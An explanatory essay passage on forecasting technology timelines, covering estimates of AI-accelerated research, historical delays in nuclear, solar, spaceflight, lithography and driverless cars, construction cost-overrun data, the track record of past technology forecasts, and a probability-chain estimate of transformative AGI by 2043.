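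Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also criticises the company for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated.

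Almost all of these figures come from companies describing their own work. Fortune reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released its account of AI-driven research, so it had a commercial reason to present its models as powerful. But the company was cautious about whether AI can design and develop its own successor, writing, "We are not there yet".

### Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

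*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR's Tom Cunningham wrote in September 2026 with eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, tries to turn such figures into a test. It asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had argued that feedback from automated research could overcome the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. Cunningham's group multiplies three quantities to see whether it does:

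(g_A / g_R) · u · 6.5 > 1

The first term is the ratio of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, to that of research effort, g_R. The group assumes that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The second term, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The last term, 6.5, is the number of points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of about 2.7. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each extra point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

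Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, it has grown by about 9% per point. Growth of 15% per point would have raised productivity about ninefold. The group concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough, particularly since the staff probably overestimated their gains.

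The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio of growth rates to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. If it grows fivefold, and efficiency still threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

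An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first ten points raised productivity to 1.5 times its original level, and the next six raised it to four times the original level. The gain over those six would be about 18% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham's group thinks the effect has been increasing and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

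The calculation also holds compute fixed, although better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on chips. That spending could accelerate progress even if the research feedback stayed below the threshold. But it works more slowly, because manufacturers and builders first have to produce working data centres.

Any acceleration might also be brief. AI is likely to help most with problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, but these gains can be limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, further work can at most double its speed. Research could slow down again once the remaining improvements are ones that AI cannot find.

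Cunningham's group thinks a narrow acceleration, for example in software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, AI systems could improve very quickly at AI research while the rest of the economy gained much less.

Forecasters disagree too. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily bring the acceleration in the METR study, because it might build a successor no faster without people than with them.

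### Narayanan and Kapoor on the limits to faster research

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more AI research means faster progress. The number of papers on AI and machine learning has been doubling in under two years, but they say researchers tend to work on ideas that are already popular. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated it for most of the past ten years. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Automated researchers trained on the existing literature could narrow the field further, though a company could also assign thousands of them to unfashionable ideas at little cost.

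They also expect learning from the real world to remain slow. The program AlphaZero needed only hours to learn to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of better software, more driving and more data, but this took over two decades because companies could not safely expand each test very far. Safety limits also slow experiments on people, such as drug trials.

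The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of learning depends on how much a system learns from each example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the task does not require decades of data. The group sees no reason why AI could not learn as efficiently as people, or more so. It adds that a better learner could learn a great deal about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations ChatGPT has each day.

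The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair, since they have spent about 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, but it shows that a mind can learn to drive without millions of miles of practice. Efficient learning shortens only part of the process, however. A better learner might need fewer drug trials, but a trial that follows patients for two years will still take two years. A company would still need many miles of driving to prove that its cars are safe, even if the software learned to drive in a day.

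The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* makes a stronger version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It claims that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. If so, a company working only inside a data centre could not develop an AI with superhuman ability in every field. It would first have to deploy the system widely, so slow adoption would hold back the technology itself as well as its effects. The claim seems too strong for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers. It is more plausible for medicine, management or politics.

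The two sides are closer on the pace of change inside AI companies than the titles of their work suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement may be possible, but expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a sudden break. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, but at a much faster rate. It adds that AI companies face little regulation and quickly adopt their own latest models.

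### Stopping on purpose

AI companies or governments could also slow research deliberately. In the same account that described Claude's growing role, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Adding more AI researchers would not overcome such a pause, because they could propose experiments but not run the training those experiments require. AI might shorten a pause by helping people develop better safeguards, if people trusted it with that work.

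Public opposition can also slow AI research by limiting compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. Cunningham's group thinks political and social barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if it were technically possible.

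## What the cases share, where they differ and how typical they are

Nobody can yet say whether AI research is late, because the best-known forecasts of an intelligence explosion have either no date or a date still to come. The other cases have had longer to run. The table gives one prominent forecast or plan for each case, or two where forecasts changed direction.

| Case | Forecast or plan | Slow step | Delay | What removed it |
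|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 3,600 GW worldwide by 2000 | Construction on site, besides weak demand | Never reached; 377 GW in 2024 | Steady orders and domestic parts in China; nothing yet in the United States |
| Solar power | 20% of US energy from renewables by 2000; later, 85 GW of solar worldwide by 2017 | Module prices, then grid connections | US share about 8% in 2020; world solar almost five times the later forecast | Factory learning cut prices; grid queues remain |
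| Space Shuttle | 60 flights a year | Refurbishing the orbiter | Never reached; nine flights in the best year | Falcon 9 avoided the problem by not reusing its upper stage |
| EUV lithography | Volume production in 2006 | Weak light source | 13 years | A source 25 times as powerful |
| Electric motors | A motor on even very small machines soon after 1904 | Redesigning machines and rebuilding factories | Probably over a decade | New factories and power from utilities |
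| Driverless cars | Open to ordinary people by 2017 | Rare situations and proof of safety | About three years for a first service; mass use has not arrived | More testing, remote staff and limited service areas |
| AI in radiology and office work | AI better than radiologists by 2021, so no need to train more | Weak results in new hospitals, payment rules, human review of code | About five years so far in radiology | Little in radiology; AI now does some code review |
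| AI data centres | 16 GW of new sites worldwide in 2026 | Grid connections and electrical equipment | Often months, sometimes years | On-site gas plants, imports and early orders, in part |
| AI research | Machines that design ever better machines (1965, no date) | Possibly compute or human judgement | Too early to measure | Possibly AI itself |

Forecasters often knew about the slow step but misjudged how much it would slow the technology. Goodman and Krymm listed construction bottlenecks, and speakers at a NASA symposium discussed how hard it would be to maintain the Shuttle cheaply. Climate modellers allowed for practical limits on solar power, but set those limits far too tight. A forecaster who lists the obstacles still has to estimate how long each will last, and that estimate can be too long or too short.

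### What goes with a long delay

Solar manufacturers do most of their work in factories, and modules became cheaper as production grew. US reactors, where crews do much of the work on site, became more expensive. Factory production helps less if the product does not yet work well enough. ASML assembles its machines in a factory, but they were still late because their light source was too weak for years.

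Delays also matter less when people have another way to reach the same goal. Chips kept improving while EUV was late because chipmakers could use immersion lithography and repeated patterning. Data centre developers built gas plants when grid connections took too long. NASA had no such alternative for the Shuttle, since every flight needed an orbiter and every orbiter had to go through the hangar. Likewise, a hospital that wants Medicare to pay for a scan needs a physician's final reading, however good its software is.

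If an error can kill someone, the builder has to show in advance that such errors are rare, which takes time even when the machine is safe enough. Proving this for driverless cars takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A faulty solar panel usually just produces less electricity, and most bad suggestions from a coding tool waste a few minutes. That is partly why the software company in He and colleagues' study could let almost a third of its pull requests through without human review.

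Finally, some technologies require their users to reorganise. Factory owners gained most from electric motors only after rearranging their machines and often replacing the building. By contrast, a household can switch to solar electricity without changing its sockets or appliances. Passengers in driverless taxis also barely have to change their habits, because the company takes on the extra work of running depots and remote support.

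Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of these four yes-or-no differences, which allow 16 combinations. The unfavourable features also tend to occur together. Reactors, for example, need work on site, can fail dangerously and are too large to allow much experimenting.

### Cost overruns in 11,011 projects

Construction records give a much larger sample. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects of 23 types. It adjusts for inflation and takes the estimate at the final decision to invest as the budget. The table gives its results for nine types. The table's last column comes from an earlier version of the same database, used in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024).

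| Project type | Average overrun | Share over budget by more than 50% | Share on or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 61% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% | 63% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% | 45% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% | 42% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 9% |
| Information technology (IT) | 73% | 18% | 59% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 3% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 0% |

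Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the pattern to modularity, the use of standard, repeated units such as solar cells. They class solar, transmission, wind and pipelines as "modular natives", which went over budget by 12% on average, compared with 54% for everything else. Extreme overruns were also rarer among modular projects. For projects that exceeded their budgets, they fitted a curve in which the share costing more than x times the budget is proportional to x^(−α), with an α of 2.63 for modular types and 0.97 for the rest. Doubling x therefore cuts that share to about a sixth for modular projects, but only to about half for the others. When α is below 1, the curve has no finite average, so a planner who budgets for the average overrun in past projects may be badly unprepared.

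The test is weaker than the size of the database suggests. There is no accepted measure of modularity, so the researchers ranked all 23 project types by average overrun and put the four with the lowest overruns in the modular group, which guarantees a difference between the groups. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and their average overrun of 14% is almost the same as that for roads, which are in the other group. IT projects make up just over half of the other group, and without them its average overrun falls from 54% to about 33%.

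The extremes of the ranking look more reliable, because a separate dataset shows a similar order. Boston University researchers collected data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Hurley reports for the university that the average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Nuclear plants did worst, with an average cost overrun of 102.5%, and solar and transmission projects did best. The risk of rising costs was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts.

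IT projects are the closest comparison for companies that install AI, and they do not fit a simple contrast between factory and site. Most meet their budgets, but a few far exceed them. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) describes a small project to customise a company's workflow that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, quotes a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg that puts the average overrun at 447% among the worst 18% of IT projects. The average overrun for all IT projects is 73%. The worst 18% alone would contribute about 80 percentage points to that average, so the other 82% must have come in slightly under budget on average.

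A project can also keep to its budget but finish late. About half of the 11,011 projects cost no more than planned, but Flyvbjerg's book reports that only 8.5% of projects met both their budget and their schedule. If the two samples are similar, most projects that stayed within budget were late. By contrast, Olympic organisers cannot easily move the opening date. Only the Tokyo Games have opened late, but every Games in the database went over budget. Data centre developers also put schedule ahead of budget when they pay extra for a transformer that will arrive on time.

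These figures compare individual projects with their budgets, which is different from forecasting how widely a technology will spread. Solar farms cost almost exactly what their owners expected in the same years that the IEA badly underestimated how many people would build.

### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

Many of the nine cases are famous because something went wrong, so long delays are probably less common than they suggest. But the list also leaves out ideas that never worked at all, since all nine technologies worked at least partly. A researcher can avoid both problems by taking an old list of forecasts and scoring every item.

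In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate them. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the panel consisted of eight experts, who used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of at least "Okay", the second-highest grade, and so counted as accurate. Forecasts of the pervasive business use of computers and of satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated, and forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

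Kahn and Wiener apparently expected 90–95% of the list to come true, though Muehlhauser acknowledges that their wording is ambiguous. If he reads them correctly, about half as many of their forecasts came true as they expected.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than about 50% in the other fields. Albright points out that in 1967 computing and communications already had long trends of falling cost and rising capability, which a forecaster could extend. Farmer and Lafond's later tests of technology costs are consistent with this explanation.

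Albright's panel counted a forecast as wrong if the innovation had not appeared by 2000, but not if it had appeared much earlier than expected. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test, in which the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of longer ones, even though the longer forecasts had wider windows.

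Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that forecasters are generally too optimistic, though it may miss some of the worst optimism, because the final delay can't be measured for an event that hasn't happened. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, but only the method and time horizon of the forecast had statistically significant effects.

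Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report much higher scores. They took 81 forecasts about the technology of 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them, giving partial credit to forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65, a statistically significant difference.

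The scoring rule explains much of the gap between 0.76 and 14%. The Army scientists, Kott and Perconti, gave full credit if any technologically advanced country had a tested prototype, if a company offered the system for sale, or if someone used it even experimentally. They deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on politics and on whether there is a war. Their result therefore shows that forecasters were good at predicting what would work, but it doesn't show whether they could predict deployment. They also gave some credit to forecasts that nothing would change, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on vehicles or aircraft.

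One collection they cite does cover adoption. Forecasters in the TechCast project predict the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. The project reports average errors of one to three years for forecasts made ten years ahead. An error of three years would just pass Fye and colleagues' test, so this record is far better than the one they found. But the project was checking its own forecasts, and it apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

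### Reasons to distrust the scores

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for collections like these to help a charitable foundation decide how far to trust long-range forecasts. He found little he could learn from them. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it included no standard of reliability. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Most forecasters also failed to say how confident they were, which matters because a forecaster who is right half the time deserves more trust if she claimed 50% confidence than 90%.

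The collections also rarely have a baseline to compare scores with. Anyone can score well by predicting easy things, such as the use of computers in business, which was already happening in 1967. Kott and Perconti cite one exception, a study of 18 predictions about mental health care. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments would occur by 2011 and that nine others would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the score is only moderately strong evidence of skill.

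Muehlhauser adds that many forecasters had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their work. The studies also cannot show why some forecasts did better than others, and their questions may have little in common with the ones people ask today. He commissioned a follow-up from researchers who worked on the 2013 study, but had trouble learning from that too.

These problems affect the overall scores more than comparisons within one collection, where the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. In all three large collections, forecasts about information technology did better than others. Their questions may have been easier, but the result is consistent with the cases, where software and chips generally advanced faster than reactors and spacecraft. The scores do not support a general rule that technologies arrive late. Forecasts about physical technologies,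 and forecasts that date an event more than ten years ahead, have a poor record, but not all of their errors are optimistic.

### The record of AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI test scores have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expected very rapid progress in *AI 2027*, one of the boldest published scenarios. When it later graded the scenario against events, it found that progress so far had been slower than predicted.

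Predictions about AI at work have more often been too optimistic. As Hinton expected, models soon beat radiologists in some tests, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Of the driverless car predictions on Brooks's list, none that had come due met his strict standard. Many of those predictions came from executives selling cars, whereas the institute surveys people with no product to sell, so the difference may partly reflect who made the forecasts.

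### Multiplying the odds of each hurdle

Some forecasters try to account for obstacles by estimating the chance of clearing each one and multiplying the results. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest whose judges gave AGI a roughly 10–45% chance by 2043. By "transformative" AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is already deployed at scale. A system that automated every office job but no physical work would not qualify.

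| Hurdle | Estimated chance of clearing it by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
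| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1.1%, so the result would be low even in a world without wars, pandemics or regulation. Running costs are the largest obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a human brain and will improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. To match a person at the same cost, an AI would then have to use about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. If the logarithm of that requirement follows a bell curve, the chance that a thousandth will be enough is about 17%, close to their estimate of 16%.

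That estimate depends on how much computation the brain performs, which nobody knows well. A machine 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a $25-an-hour worker would cost about $2.5 million an hour to do the same work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one human equivalent costs about $15,000, or roughly 34 cents an hour if it runs continuously for five years. With their figure and the same bell curve, the 16% would become about 90%. But the final result would rise only from 0.4% to a little over 2%, because the other nine factors would stay the same.

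A long chain of this kind tends to give a low probability. Ten hurdles with a 90% chance each leave a 35% chance of clearing them all, and ten at 80% leave 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to produce low odds. They say it can mislead by ignoring alternative routes or by treating linked hurdles as independent, and argue that they avoided both errors.

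The pseudonymous writer Gwern raises the alternative-routes objection in the essay *Technology Forecasting*. According to Gwern, critics often find a fatal problem with one design and conclude that the goal is out of reach, when engineers need only one design that works. The Manhattan Project, for example, pursued several methods of making bomb material at once. If five independent methods each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Multiplying the chances of clearing each hurdle is valid only if every route has to clear them all, either because of a law of physics or because nobody can find a way round a particular step.

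Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer this by keeping most of their hurdles general. They do not require a particular algorithm, for example, though they assume that AGI will run on conventional chips from expensive factories. Even a general hurdle can be easier than it looks. Chipmakers used immersion to print finer features than experts had thought possible without a new light source. But alternative routes can also fail together. If all five methods need the same cheap chips, they will all fail if those chips turn out to be expensive, so the true chance is below 67%.

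Linked hurdles have the opposite effect on a chain. For two hurdles A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

Suppose two bottlenecks, A and B, each have a 50% chance of being cleared. If they are independent, the chance of clearing both is 25%. If clearing A raises the chance of clearing B to 90%, the chance of clearing both is 45%.

The error grows with more hurdles. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research turns out to be easy and an 80% chance that it is hard. Each of five technical hurdles has a 90% chance of being cleared if research is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. The average chance for each hurdle is then 42%, close to the typical figure for the first five in the table. Multiplying five 42% chances together gives 1.3%, but the correct answer is about 12%, nine times as high, because most of the chance of clearing all five comes from the case where research is easy.

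Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their figures already take these links into account, since each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. They expect much faster construction of chip factories and power plants in a world close to AGI, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war, so not all the links raise the odds. The dispute is whether they adjusted their estimates enough, particularly for running costs. They doubt that AI will greatly speed up progress in hardware. A reader who expects AI to help design cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms should give the running-cost step much better odds once the first two steps have succeeded.

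Sanders's and Allyn-Feuer's forecasting records offer limited help. Sanders, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, has done well in several forecasting competitions. One success Allyn-Feuer lists is his 2016 forecast that highly automated cars, which need no human driver within a limited area, would not be commercialised or close to it by 2021. But Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in October 2020, so whether the forecast was right depends on how large a service has to be to count.

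Gwern's argument has a different weakness when the question includes a deadline. Gwern treats a 20-year error as "a minor error of timing". Engineers with several routes to a goal will probably reach it eventually, but a forecast made in 2023 for 2043 covers only 20 years, and trying a second route after the first fails could use up most of them.
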